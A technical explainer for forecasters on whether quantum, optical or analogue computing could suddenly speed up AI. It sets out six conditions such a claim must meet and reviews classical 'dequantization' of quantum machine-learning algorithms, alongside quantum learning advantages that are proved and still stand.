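# How forecasters should weigh claims that a new computing paradigm will suddenly accelerate AI

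## What a new kind of computer would have to do to speed up AI

A paradigm claim is a claim that a different kind of computer will quickly and greatly increase the computing power useful for AI. Candidates include quantum computers, which calculate with the states of quantum systems such as single ions; optical chips, which calculate with light; and analogue chips, which represent numbers as continuous quantities such as voltages. Forecasters argue over these claims because a jump in computing power could shorten the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far above it.

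In *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI*, an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Spiropulu and Neven (2026) predict that by AI's hundredth birthday, it "will have morphed into Quantum AI", meaning AI with access to quantum computing. Maria Spiropulu is a Caltech physicist who co-founded a quantum networking company, and Hartmut Neven runs Google's quantum laboratory, so both know the field well and have a stake in it. They don't say when AI was born, so the deadline could be 2050, counting from the start of their timeline, or 2056, counting from the workshop that gave the field its name.

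That prediction is for slow progress, but the essay also gives some grounds for predicting fast progress. Suppose a training set has n examples, the network has about n adjustable numbers, and training makes t passes over the data. An ordinary data centre then needs a number of steps proportional to t·n². A quantum method that Neven and two colleagues proposed in 2021 would reduce this to n + t·log n. With a trillion examples and a single pass, the number of steps would fall from 10²⁴ to about 10¹², a trillionfold saving if we ignore how long each quantum step takes. Spiropulu and Neven attach large caveats. The method covers only certain networks, and it needs a memory device that nobody knows how to build at a reasonable cost. They also write "We don't know yet" about whether quantum versions of machine learning will do better in practice.

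In the other, bolder example, a commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Quantum advantage in learning from experiments* wrote that if quantum computers become practical for AI, "a hard takeoff is virtually guaranteed", meaning a fast one. The commenter predicted that if AI companies routinely use quantum computers by 2030, a hard takeoff will happen by 2040, but gave no probability that the condition will be met. Other commenters doubted the premise. They pointed out that the experiment behind the post concerned learning about physical quantum systems and had nothing to do with machine learning as AI companies practise it.

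New claims continue to appear. In November 2026, Digital Journal ran a story from the news agency AFP, *Quantum could solve AI energy drain, says tech founder*, about the Australian startup Diraq, which is testing a small silicon-based quantum computer in a commercial data centre in Sydney.

### What AI hardware does now

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large collection of numbers called weights. Training repeatedly feeds the network examples, measures how wrong its outputs are, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Inference runs the trained network to answer a request. Both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices, and moving those numbers between memory and the circuits that do the arithmetic.

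How fast a chip moves data matters as much as how fast it does arithmetic. *All About Rooflines*, in How To Scale Your Model, a 2025 guide by Google DeepMind engineers, explains that a job takes at least as long as the slower of its two parts, the arithmetic or the data transfer. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 990 trillion operations a second and reads about 3.35 trillion bytes a second from its memory. When it applies a square matrix with 8,192 rows, stored at two bytes per weight, to a single token (the word fragment that language models work with), the arithmetic takes about 0.14 microseconds and loading the weights takes about 40. A chip with infinitely fast arithmetic and the same memory would finish this job no sooner. The arithmetic takes as long as the loading only when the chip handles about 300 tokens at once, which is why operators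 batch many requests together.

A headline figure for arithmetic speed is a poor guide to how useful a chip is. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) proposes an index that also counts memory and communication between chips. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that, by this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

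The chips that do this work now are classical computers, that is, ordinary non-quantum ones. Most are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which PBS News' *What are AI chips, and what's so special about Nvidia's?* (2026) traces back to their beginnings as helpers to a computer's main processor. Google designs its own alternative, the tensor processing unit or TPU. It is little more than a core that specialises in multiplying matrices, attached to a stack of fast memory, as How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About TPUs* describes it. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database kept by a research institute that tracks AI trends, Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei together account for the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity. Google alone holds about a quarter of what chipmakers have sold since 2022, and about three quarters of Google's share is TPUs, by the count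 in Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*

### What a quantum computer does differently

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer, can be in a superposition of both, written α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. The numbers α and β are called amplitudes, and their squared magnitudes add up to one. Describing n qubits takes 2ⁿ amplitudes (Hur, 2026, *When Quantum Meets AI*), so 300 qubits need about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

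Popular accounts tend to leave out what happens when the qubits are measured. Measurement gives one outcome at random, with a probability equal to the squared magnitude of its amplitude, and destroys the superposition. Measuring 300 qubits therefore gives a user only 300 ordinary bits. Because the outcome is random, the machine can't just try every answer and report the best one. A quantum algorithm has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers reinforce each other, and researchers know how to do this only for particular problems.

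Quantum speedups vary enormously in size. Shor's algorithm factors large numbers with an exponential speedup over every known classical method, meaning that its advantage grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Grover's algorithm searches N unsorted items in about √N steps, where a classical computer needs about N. This is a polynomial speedup, which grows only as a fixed power of N. The table below compares the two kinds of speedup for a task that takes a classical computer N steps and a quantum computer either √N steps (polynomial) or log₂ N steps (exponential). The assumed speeds, chosen for illustration, are a billion steps a second for the classical computer and a thousand for the quantum one.

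| N | Classical | Quantum, polynomial speedup | Quantum, exponential speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 0.001 seconds | 1 second | 0.02 seconds |
| 10¹² | 17 minutes | 17 minutes | 0.04 seconds |
| 10¹⁸ | 32 years | 12 days | 0.06 seconds |

On small problems the quantum machine is slower whether its speedup is polynomial or exponential. With a polynomial speedup, it catches up only at a trillion steps, and it would need even more steps if more classical processors worked in parallel. An exponential speedup soon outweighs any difference in clock speed. Most of the excitement about quantum AI therefore depends on exponential speedups, which are available only for some problems. Swayne (2026), in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, reports that in November 2026 an AI-assisted proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture established that exponential reductions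 in how often a quantum computer must read its input require structure in the problem.

Operations on qubits also sometimes fail. The best superconducting machines had a little over 100 qubits and an error rate approaching one in a thousand for each two-qubit operation, according to Quantum Frontiers' *Quantum computing in the second quantum century* (2025). Trapped-ion machines had fewer errors but ran orders of magnitude more slowly. At one error in a thousand, a run of 1,000 operations has a 37% chance of finishing without an error, and a run of 10,000, which is still far shorter than useful algorithms generally need, has a chance of about one in 22,000.

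The remedy is error correction. Engineers encode one logical qubit, a more reliable unit, across many physical qubits and repeatedly measure certain combinations of them. These measurements reveal errors without measuring the stored state, which would destroy it. A classical computer, the decoder, then works out which errors occurred. In December 2026 Quantinuum announced a computation on logical qubits in which GPUs did the decoding while the computation ran. *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation* (Ur Rehman, 2026) describes the computation as universal, meaning that it drew on a complete set of operations, and fault-tolerant, meaning that it kept errors in check throughout. So error correction works in the laboratory, but this does not establish how many extra qubits or how much extra time it would need at scale.

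The remaining difficulty is loading the data. AI training data sits in ordinary memory, and many quantum learning algorithms assume that the computer can read all of it in superposition. The device that would allow this, quantum random access memory (QRAM), exists only as a proposal. Hur warns that the hardware needed to keep QRAM working might cancel out the speedup, and that without QRAM, loading the data can reduce an exponential advantage to at most a polynomial one.

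### Six conditions

A new computing paradigm must meet several conditions to speed up AI. First, it must be faster than the best possible classical method, not just the best one known when the speedup is announced. Researchers have dequantized several well-known quantum algorithms, meaning they found classical algorithms that are at most polynomially slower, given comparable access to the data.

The speedup must also apply to AI workloads. Enthusiasts most often go wrong here, by treating a speedup on other problems as a speedup for AI. Many of the best examples in Spiropulu and Neven's essay, such as factoring, working out the shape of molecules, and modelling electrons in fusion fuel, are problems in mathematics, physics or chemistry. A quantum computer that produced better chemistry data would help people train better chemistry models, which would be valuable, but it would not make the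 next language model cheaper to train.

The advantage also has to outweigh the overhead of data loading and error correction. Spiropulu and Neven list eight machine-learning tasks and the quantum algorithms researchers have proposed for each. Only two, linear regression and dimensionality reduction, have an exponential speedup, and for both they caution that getting data in and out adds overhead. They also cite methods that need no QRAM, including a 2026 technique called quantum oracle sketching, whose exponential advantage is in memory. For optical and analogue chips, the equivalent hurdles are limited precision and the overhead of converting signals to and from digital form.

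Someone also has to build the machine in time. The theoretical computer scientist Aaronson, in *My Optimistic Vision for 2050*, thinks that all the key ideas and components for a fault-tolerant quantum computer are in place and that the remaining engineering "might take a few years, or a decade or more". He sees the difficulty in the applications. The research firm Gartner expects no large-scale business use of AI to run on quantum hardware by 2028, according to Davison (2026), in *AI workloads won't run at scale on quantum hardware soon*. Delay matters more here than in most industries because classical computing capacity is growing quickly. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that total AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. At that rate, a machine that arrives two years late would compete with about eleven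 times as much classical capacity as one that arrives on time.

A new kind of computer would usually have to be made in large numbers to speed up AI. In May 2026 the world's AI chips had the computing power of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You) estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of that year, equal to another 2 million H100s. If one unit of some new machine did the work of a thousand H100s, its maker would have to deliver 20,000 units to double the May total. Mass production would hardly matter if the machine offered a true exponential speedup for training itself, because a handful of machines could then outdo every data centre on Earth. A machine with a tenfold or hundredfold gain would still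 have to be mass-produced.

Finally, AI progress has to depend on what the new machine supplies. Spiropulu and Neven argue that it does, because neural networks took off when hardware and datasets grew, as a result of that growth, while the algorithms stayed much the same. The market gives this some support. Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) notes that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, and companies would buy extra computing power at once. How much faster AI would then improve depends on what else limits it, which is the subject of takeoff models.

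All six conditions must hold, so their probabilities multiply. A forecaster who gives each one a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets 12% for all six; at 90% each, the result is 53%. Anyone can misuse this method to make a claim look hopeless by splitting it into enough conditions and setting each probability a little too low. Meeting one condition can also make others more likely. A proved, enormous speedup on a task that AI companies care about would attract the money to build the machine and then many more. Forecasters should estimate the probabilities separately for each technology, since optical chips could succeed where quantum computers fail.

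### Base rates and the evidence for each condition

Forecasters can base a probability such as 70% on how often something happened in comparable past cases. This frequency is the base rate, and the reference class is the set of cases the forecaster chooses as comparable. For instance, to judge whether a newly announced laboratory result will last, a forecaster can count how many earlier results of the same kind lasted.

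A forecast can depend on which reference class the forecaster chooses. In *AI Chip Architectures*, Peake counts dozens of designs in serious development and lists those that have won real deployment: GPUs, TPUs and Amazon's similar Trainium chips, the dinner-plate-sized processors made by Cerebras, and Groq's inference chips. That is a respectable record for the class "new chip designs for AI". But all of these are digital electronic chips. The survey includes optical and analogue designs among those in development but not among those deployed, so it lists no successes for the class "chips that compute by different physics". A narrow class resembles the new case more closely but may contain only a few examples, while a broad class has more examples that resemble it less. It is safer to try several classes and see whether the forecast changes.

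The success rate of similar past claims is more useful for judging some conditions than others. It is often the best evidence available on whether a company will meet a delivery date on its roadmap. Other people's failed conjectures are no reason to doubt a proven theorem, though forecasters still have to check whether the theorem's assumptions fit AI.

| Condition | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
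| The speedup is real against the best classical method | Proofs; classical attempts to reproduce laboratory claims |
| It applies to AI workloads | The exact task that a theorem or experiment covers; benchmark tests on ordinary data |
| It survives data loading and error correction | Cost estimates in qubits, operations and running time |
| Engineers build the machine in time | Past roadmaps set beside what companies delivered |
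| Manufacturers make it in quantity | Sales and deployment of earlier alternative chips |
| AI progress depends on it | Models of how computing power feeds into AI research |

Statistics on discontinuities are another kind of evidence, and they apply to all six rows. A discontinuity is a jump in a measured trend equal to many years of progress at the earlier rate. Technologies can improve a great deal gradually, so a claim that a new paradigm will bring sudden progress needs separate evidence about suddenness. These statistics indicate how often technologies have improved suddenly, whatever the mechanism.

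## Proofs that classical algorithms can match quantum machine-learning speedups

Several exponential quantum speedups for machine learning turned out to be only polynomial when researchers looked hard for better classical algorithms. Most of these speedups build on a 2008 quantum algorithm whose own speedup still stands.

### The algorithm for linear systems

*Quantum algorithm for linear systems of equations* (Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd, 2008; journal version 2009) gave a quantum method for solving linear systems, known as HHL after its inventors. A linear system is a set of N equations in N unknowns, written Ax = b, where A is a matrix of known coefficients, b is a list of known numbers and x is the list to find. Fitting a regression line means solving one. Just writing out x takes N steps, while HHL's running time grows only with the logarithm of N.

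HHL first stores b in the amplitudes of about log₂ N qubits, so 40 qubits can hold a trillion numbers. Phase estimation then splits this state into components along the matrix's eigenvectors, the directions that the matrix stretches without turning, and records each stretching factor in spare qubits. To solve the system, the algorithm must divide each component by its factor. It does this by rotating one more qubit through an angle that depends on the factor and then measuring that qubit. The measurement succeeds only some of the time, so the algorithm uses a variant of Grover's search to make success more likely. The final state has amplitudes proportional to the entries of x.

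HHL's running time is roughly s²κ²·log N/ε, where s is the largest number of nonzero entries in any row, ε is the acceptable error, and κ is the condition number, the ratio of A's largest singular value to its smallest. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches vectors in different directions. One of the best classical methods, the conjugate gradient method, takes about N·s·√κ·log(1/ε) steps on a common class of matrices. For a trillion equations with ten nonzero entries per row, an error of 1% and a condition number of 100, HHL takes about 4 × 10⁹ steps and the classical method about 5 × 10¹⁴, ignoring constant factors. With a condition number of a million, HHL takes about 4 × 10¹⁷ and the classical method about 5 × 10¹⁶, so HHL loses its advantage. *Quantum algorithm for systems of linear equations with exponentially improved dependence on precision* (Childs, Kothari and Somma,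 2015) later improved the running time by replacing the factor 1/ε with a power of log(1/ε).

The speedup also requires a fast way to put b into quantum form, and it holds only if the user needs a summary of x rather than all of it. Each run ends in a measurement that returns a single index, so the user never sees x itself. Repeated runs can estimate one summary, such as the total weight of some of the entries, but reading out all of x would take at least N runs and eliminate the speedup.

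Under these conditions, the speedup has strong theoretical support. Harrow and colleagues showed how to turn any quantum computation into a linear system. A computation with T operations becomes a sparse matrix whose condition number is proportional to T, and sampling from the solution gives the computation's output. A classical algorithm that matched HHL on every sparse, well-conditioned system could therefore simulate any quantum computer efficiently. Most researchers believe this is impossible, though nobody has proved it.

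According to *Vast World of Quantum Advantage* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2026), HHL inspired hundreds of further algorithms for machine learning, optimisation and numerical linear algebra, many with claims of exponential speedup. HHL's guarantee does not extend to these algorithms, because it covers sparse systems in general, and a more specialised problem may be much easier for a classical computer.

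### A recommendation system and its classical match

Kerenidis and Prakash (2016), in *Quantum Recommendation Systems*, studied how companies like Netflix and Amazon can recommend products to users. The data form a table with a row for each user and a column for each product, and most entries are missing. They had in mind about 100 million users and a million products. Like earlier researchers who designed classical algorithms, they assumed that the complete table is close to a matrix of low rank k, which means roughly that k types of customer account for most of what people like.

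Classical systems reconstructed an approximation of the whole table, in time that grew as a power of the number of users and products. Kerenidis and Prakash saw that a recommender needs only one good product for one user. Their algorithm turns the user's row into a quantum state and projects it onto the table's k main directions. Measuring the result returns a product with probability proportional to the square of its estimated value. The running time grows as a power of k and of the logarithm of the table's size, which was exponentially faster than any classical method known at the time.

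The algorithm also avoided the usual objections to HHL. Kerenidis and Prakash fully described a data structure for the input, the output was an ordinary product recommendation, and the running time did not depend on sparsity or the condition number. But they had shown a speedup only over the known classical algorithms. In his survey *Quantum Computing in the NISQ era and beyond* (2018), the physicist John Preskill called the speedup significant and noted that nobody had a convincing argument that the task was impossible for a classical computer.

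Scott Aaronson recalls in *Customers who liked this quantum recommendation engine might also like its dequantization* that he asked Ewin Tang, then an undergraduate at the University of Texas at Austin, to prove that every classical algorithm must make a number of queries that grows as a power of the table's dimensions. He thought this was obviously true because the quantum algorithm relied on phase estimation, which Shor's factoring algorithm also uses.

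Tang could not find the proof and began to suspect that a fast classical algorithm existed. Tang hesitated to believe it because "Scott seemed to think there wasn't one, and he was the authority", according to Quanta Magazine's story *Major Quantum Computing Advance Made Obsolete by Teenager*. In June 2018 Tang explained the algorithm to a group of experts in Berkeley, including Kerenidis and Prakash. After four hours of lectures and questions they agreed that it looked right, and Tang, aged 18, posted it online in July. The published version is *A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems* (Tang, 2019).

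Forecasters can learn from the experts' mistake. The experts had good reasons to believe in the speedup, but much of their confidence came from the absence of a known fast classical algorithm, and few people had looked for one. The hard part of Tang's method, a fast way to approximate low-rank matrices, dated from 1998. Tang writes in a later blog post, *An overview of quantum-inspired classical sampling*, that researchers at the time apparently didn't notice that this technique could also produce fast recommendations.

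### How the classical algorithm works

Tang started from a tree that Kerenidis and Prakash had specified for loading quantum states. The leaves hold the squares of a vector's entries, and each node above holds the sum of the two below it. For the vector (1, 2, 2, 4), the leaves hold 1, 4, 4 and 16, the middle nodes hold 5 and 20, and the top holds 25. A classical program can walk down from the top, choosing each branch with probability proportional to the value at its node. It goes right with probability 20/25 and then right again with probability 16/20, so it reaches the fourth entry 64% of the time. Measuring the corresponding quantum state gives the fourth entry with the same probability. A vector with a million entries needs a tree only 20 levels deep.

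So anyone who can load the quantum state from this tree can also use an ordinary computer to look up any entry of the vector, read off the vector's length, and draw entries with probability proportional to their squares. These abilities are called sampling and query access.

Consider the inner product of two vectors x and y, each of length 1. It is the sum of all the products xᵢyᵢ, and it measures how similar the vectors are. Computing it directly for vectors with a trillion entries takes a trillion multiplications. Instead, draw an index i with probability xᵢ², calculate yᵢ/xᵢ, repeat, and average the results. The expected value of each result is

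Σ xᵢ² · (yᵢ/xᵢ) = Σ xᵢyᵢ,

which is the inner product. The expected value of its square is

Σ xᵢ² · (yᵢ/xᵢ)² = Σ yᵢ² = 1,

or less than 1 if x has zeros where y does not. The variance is therefore at most 1, and the average of 10,000 draws has a standard error of at most 1/√10,000 = 0.01. The number of entries does not come into it. For x = (0.6, 0.8) and y = (0.8, 0.6), the first index comes up 36% of the time and gives 1.333, the second comes up 64% of the time and gives 0.75, and the average tends to 0.96, the correct answer.

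An error of 0.01 is good enough only when the inner product is much larger than 0.01. Two random directions in a trillion dimensions typically have an inner product of about one millionth. Measuring that by sampling would take around a trillion draws, which is no better than reading every entry. A quantum computer would need around a million steps, a quadratic advantage, because its error falls in proportion to the number of steps instead of the square root of that number.

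Recommendations also require the table's main directions. Tang's algorithm samples rows, favouring those with large entries, and then columns, favouring those with large entries in the chosen rows. The entries where these rows and columns cross form a small square matrix. After some rescaling, an ordinary routine finds this matrix's main directions. Combined with the sampled rows, they closely approximate the main directions of the whole table. The size of the small matrix depends on the rank and the permitted error, not on the number of users or products.

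To recommend products to a user, the algorithm estimates the inner product of that user's row with each sampled row, by the method above. A small matrix multiplication converts these estimates into weights. The user's predicted preferences are a weighted sum of the sampled rows, but writing out that sum would take a step for every product. The algorithm instead draws a product from one of the sampled rows and accepts or rejects it, with a probability that gives the accepted products the right distribution.

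Tang's algorithm refuted the exponential speedup but was far from practical. The proven bound on its running time grows as the twelfth power of the rank and of 1/ε, where ε is the error. With a rank of 10 and an error of 10%, those two factors alone multiply to 10²⁴, about ten billion times the number of entries in a table of 100 million users and a million products. Tang expected the true exponents to be much smaller, and later work on related problems reduced them.

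### What else fell

*Quantum principal component analysis only achieves an exponential speedup because of its…* (Tang, 2018) soon gave classical matches for two well-known quantum algorithms by Seth Lloyd, Masoud Mohseni and Patrick Rebentrost. Their principal component algorithm finds the few directions along which a dataset varies most, and their clustering algorithm measures how far a data point lies from the average of a group. The inner-product method alone is enough to match the clustering algorithm. Its running time is proportional to 1/ε², compared with 1/ε for the quantum algorithm, so the quantum algorithm keeps a quadratic advantage.

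In 2018, classical algorithms also matched the quantum speedups for low-rank linear systems, including low-rank regression. In October 2019, *Sampling-based sublinear low-rank matrix arithmetic framework for dequantizing quantum machine learning* extended the approach to the quantum singular value transformation, a general framework that applies a chosen function to the singular values of a matrix. Most quantum linear algebra fits into this framework, and its classical counterpart reproduces the earlier classical results as special cases.

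Some recent proposals had seemed less likely to be matched by classical algorithms. One concerned kernel methods, which make predictions from the similarity between data points. Random features approximate those similarities with less computation, and optimized random features are chosen to suit the data. A 2020 quantum algorithm could sample optimized random features in a time that grew as a power of the number of input dimensions. The obvious classical method has to invert a matrix that, with 20 dimensions and ten possible values in each, has 10²⁰ rows. The usual sampling techniques did not apply, because nobody had sampling access to that matrix and it could have full rank.

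*A Quantum-Inspired Dequantization Method for Diagonally Weighted Matrix Functions* (Isogai, Murao and Yamasaki, September 2026) gives a way around this. The matrix is built from a list of weights, which describe the data, and a table of similarities. A classical program can sample from the weights alone. Their squares add up to 1, so at most 100 of them can be 0.1 or larger, and sampling soon finds these. The program then treats the other weights as zero and does the calculation on the small block of the matrix that corresponds to the large ones.

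The remaining speedup is polynomial but could be very large. The quantum running time is proportional to a ratio that measures how demanding the problem is, while the classical bound grows as the eighteenth power of that ratio. At a ratio of 10, this factor is 10 for the quantum algorithm and 10¹⁸ for the classical one. Isogai and colleagues do not claim that 18 is the best possible exponent.

*Towards Surrogate Based Dequantization of Quantum Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez-Grasa, Jerbi and colleagues, September 2026) extended dequantization to algorithms that learn by trial and error. In quantum Q-learning, an adjustable quantum circuit replaces the neural network that estimates how good each action is. Any such circuit computes a weighted sum of fixed features, which depend on how it encodes its input. A classical kernel method can therefore search a set of functions that includes every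 function the circuit could compute, without simulating the circuit.

Rodriguez-Grasa and colleagues proved that this classical method gets close, in polynomial time, to the best policy that quantum Q-learning could find if relatively few features matter, those features are the ones the task depends on, and a classical computer can evaluate the kernel quickly. The proof also assumes that the learner receives uniformly random situations and actions, whereas in most applications it has to explore. The result is much weaker than Tang's and leaves open whether the classical method can match quantum Q-learning in ordinary reinforcement learning.

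### How large a gap remains

Chakrabarti, Herman and colleagues settled how far classical algorithms of Tang's type can close the gap with quantum algorithms in the worst case, in *The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra Is Tight* (October 2026). They measure the difficulty of a matrix by ρ, its Frobenius norm divided by its largest singular value. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. If a matrix has k equal nonzero singular values and the rest are zero, ρ is √k, so ρ² is a kind of effective rank.

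For a fixed condition number and accuracy, a quantum computer with QRAM can sample from the solution of a linear system with about ρ queries to the data. Early classical algorithms with sampling and query access needed about ρ⁶ queries, and by 2023 researchers had reduced this to about ρ⁴. Nobody knew whether it could be reduced to ρ², which would have left only a quadratic quantum speedup. Chakrabarti and colleagues ruled this out by proving that on some matrices every classical algorithm of this kind needs at least about ρ⁴/log ρ queries. An AI model discovered the argument they used.

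For ρ = 100, ignoring constant factors, the quantum computer makes about 100 queries. The best classical algorithm makes about 100 million, and no classical algorithm can make fewer than about 22 million on the hardest matrices. If a classical algorithm with ρ² queries had been possible, it would have needed only 10,000. Whether a quartic speedup would be worthwhile on real hardware depends on the overhead of error correction.

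The proof uses matrices that contain a block of n² entries, all of the same known size but with unknown signs. Sampling reveals nothing about these signs because the sampling probabilities depend only on the sizes, and each lookup reveals at most one sign. Part of the solution consists of n numbers, each of which depends on a sum of all n² signs, added or subtracted in a different pattern. A correct sampler must return the larger numbers more often. Reading only a small share of the signs gives a program little information about which numbers are larger, so it must read at least about a 1/log n fraction of the block. Since ρ² is proportional to n for these matrices, this requires at least on the order of ρ⁴/log ρ queries.

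Real datasets usually have structure that a block of arbitrary signs lacks, so the gap on typical machine-learning problems could be much smaller. The theorem also counts queries, not running time, and covers only sampling from a solution. Estimating a single number can be far easier. In the family of matrices that Chakrabarti and colleagues use for principal components, a classical program can estimate the largest eigenvalue to within 0.01 without any queries. But they also describe a family with a gap wider than quartic, where one quantum query is enough and the number of classical queries grows in proportion to the number of unknown signs.

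### What still stands

ρ also explains why classical algorithms haven't matched HHL's speedup. In a well-conditioned system of N equations, all the singular values are of similar size, so ρ² is at least N/κ². A classical cost that grows as a power of ρ therefore grows as a power of N, while HHL's cost on sparse systems grows with log N. This fits the rule of thumb Tang suggests in the blog post, that linear algebra problems that reduce to a few dimensions can probably be dequantized. Some high-dimensional problems provably can't be. For example, Fourier sampling, which means sampling from a certain transform of a vector with n entries, takes a number of classical queries proportional to n, even with sampling access to the vector.

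These proofs don't undermine the quantum speedup for factoring either. The input is a single number, so there is no large dataset to load and no data structure for a classical algorithm to exploit. Huang and colleagues point out that nobody has found an efficient classical method despite decades of research and enormous financial incentives.

This weakens claims that a new computing paradigm will suddenly accelerate AI, because machine-learning data often lie close to a low-dimensional space, where Tang's methods work best. Tang wrote that the quantum algorithms for low-dimensional data had been the most practical in the quantum machine-learning literature.

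| Quantum proposal | Claimed speedup | Classical match | Years between | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factoring, 1994 | Exponential over known methods | None | 32 so far | Exponential over known methods |
| Sparse linear systems (HHL), 2008 | Exponential | None | 18 so far | Exponential, unless classical computers can simulate quantum ones efficiently |
| Clustering, 2013 | Exponential | 2018 | 5 | Quadratic |
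| Principal components, 2014 | Exponential | 2018 | 4 | Quartic in the worst case |
| Recommendations, 2016 | Exponential | 2018 | 2 | Polynomial |
| Singular value transformation with QRAM, 2018 | Exponential | 2019 | 1 | Quartic in the worst case for many tasks |
| Optimized random features, 2020 | Exponential in the number of input dimensions | 2026 | 6 | Polynomial, with an eighteenth power in the classical bound |

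The table lists the matched algorithms above that can be dated to a single proposal, plus factoring and HHL, the main ones that remain unmatched. It leaves out low-rank linear systems, which grew out of HHL over several papers, and quantum Q-learning, whose proven advantages applied only to artificial problems. Years refer to the first public version, except for principal components, where the year refers to the journal article.

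"Five out of seven" is not a reliable base rate, because researchers seldom publish failed searches for classical algorithms and may never have seriously tried to match many of the quantum algorithms based on HHL. The five matches are also not independent. Tang produced three of them in 2018 with the same few tools, which the 2019 framework then generalised, so counting two discoveries is more accurate than counting five. The delays before each match are more informative. They ranged from one to six years, so two or three years without a match is only weak evidence that a speedup will last.

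### Is the comparison fair?

One objection is that sampling and query access is itself a strong assumption. Building the tree takes at least one pass through the data, so a company that has its data in an ordinary list and wants a single answer gains nothing from an algorithm that is fast only once the tree exists. Tang concedes this, and also that the recommendation algorithm assumes the company already knows a constant fraction of all preferences. Standard methods can work with a fraction of roughly k/(m + n), up to logarithmic factors, for k customer types, m users and n products. With 100 customer types and 100 million users, that is about one preference in a million.

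Tang answers that the quantum algorithms rely on even stronger assumptions. Preparing a quantum state from an arbitrary list of n numbers takes at least about √n quantum queries and requires a quantum computer, while classical sampling runs on existing machines. Huang and colleagues add that the best known designs for error-corrected QRAM need physical resources that grow in proportion to the amount of data. The comparison therefore seems fair for data that begin in ordinary memory. If an exponential speedup disappears when the classical algorithm gets equivalent access to the data, the speedup came from the loading assumption.

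The comparison is less fair when the data are quantum, for example when they come from a physics experiment. A scientist may then hold copies of a quantum state without being able to look up its amplitudes. Chakrabarti and colleagues cite Jordan Cotler, Hsin-Yuan Huang and Jarrod McClean, who showed that on some learning tasks a classical algorithm with sampling and query access is exponentially faster than a quantum algorithm that has only copies of the state. With such data, nobody would have that access in practice, so granting it to the classical algorithm can hide a real quantum advantage.

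Rodriguez-Grasa and colleagues stress that, even for ordinary data, a classical match limits the quantum speedup but doesn't eliminate it. *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* (2024) similarly notes that the quantum algorithm for recommendations could still be faster in practice if the tree takes little computation to build. These proofs compare queries and running time, so they don't cover advantages in other resources, such as the memory advantage of quantum oracle sketching.

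## Quantum learning advantages that are proved and still stand

For some learning tasks, researchers have proved that no classical algorithm can match a quantum one. These proofs are the best reason not to dismiss claims about new computing paradigms out of hand. *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, April 2026) contains the most important one. It proves that a small quantum computer can learn from ordinary data with exponentially less memory than any classical machine needs. Google's Hartmut Neven is a co-author. The method, quantum oracle sketching, needs no QRAM. However, its proven advantage is mainly in memory, and AI companies mostly want speed.

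### How quantum oracle sketching works

Suppose the data are a table of N yes-or-no entries. Many quantum algorithms need to query such a table in superposition, which means flipping the sign of the amplitude at every position where the entry is yes. Each amplitude is a complex number with a size and an angle, called its phase, and flipping the sign turns the phase by 180 degrees.

In quantum oracle sketching, the computer receives M randomly chosen entries from a table of N entries, one at a time. If an entry is yes, the computer turns the phase at that position by 180 × N/M degrees. It then discards the entry, whether yes or no. Each entry comes up about M/N times, so the turns for each yes entry add up to about 180 degrees. With a table of 1,000 entries and a million samples, each turn is 0.18 degrees. A given yes entry comes up 1,000 times, give or take 32, so its total turn is 180 degrees,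 give or take 6.

Randomness of this kind usually ruins a quantum computation. For small random operations in general, the error is proportional to N²/M, so even one query would take about N² samples, which would erase the advantage. Zhao and colleagues avoid this because turns for different entries act on different amplitudes, so their errors don't build on one another and the error is proportional to N/M instead.

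An algorithm usually makes many queries, and their errors add up. To keep the total error below ε over Q queries, each query may have an error of only ε/Q and therefore needs about NQ/ε samples. The total is

M ≈ NQ²/ε,

so ten times as many queries take a hundred times as many samples. Zhao and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this square. They also extend the technique to lists of numbers and sparse matrices, which lets it feed algorithms like HHL. To get results out, they repeatedly measure the final state and turn the outcomes into a compact classical model, which can then classify new items on an ordinary computer.

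### What the theorems say

One theorem is about estimating a summary of the solution to a sparse, well-conditioned linear system with N unknowns. The summary could be the heat given off by part of an electrical network. A quantum computer can do this from about N samples, up to logarithmic factors, with a memory that grows only as a power of log N. No classical machine with a memory of N^0.99, or N to any other constant power below one, can do it from the same number of samples, even with unlimited computing time. For a trillion unknowns, log₂ N is about 40 and N^0.99 is about 760 billion.

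Similar theorems cover sorting items into two classes and finding the direction along which a dataset varies most. For a dataset with D features, the quantum computer needs memory that grows as a power of log D, while a classical computer with memory of size D^0.99 fails.

The classical limit comes from counting information. Zhao and colleagues construct data in which every useful fact is scattered over a block of N noisy samples. A machine with S bits of memory can carry at most S bits from one block to the next, and M samples contain M/N blocks, so it can collect at most about S·M/N bits. If the problem takes Q_C classical queries, the machine needs roughly that many bits. Substituting the quantum sample count M ≈ NQ² gives

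S ≥ Q_C/Q², up to a constant factor.

Any problem with a more than quadratic gap in queries therefore also has a gap in memory. Zhao and colleagues use Forrelation, the problem of deciding whether one list of signs is correlated with the Fourier transform of another. A quantum computer can solve it with a constant number of queries, while a classical computer needs nearly N.

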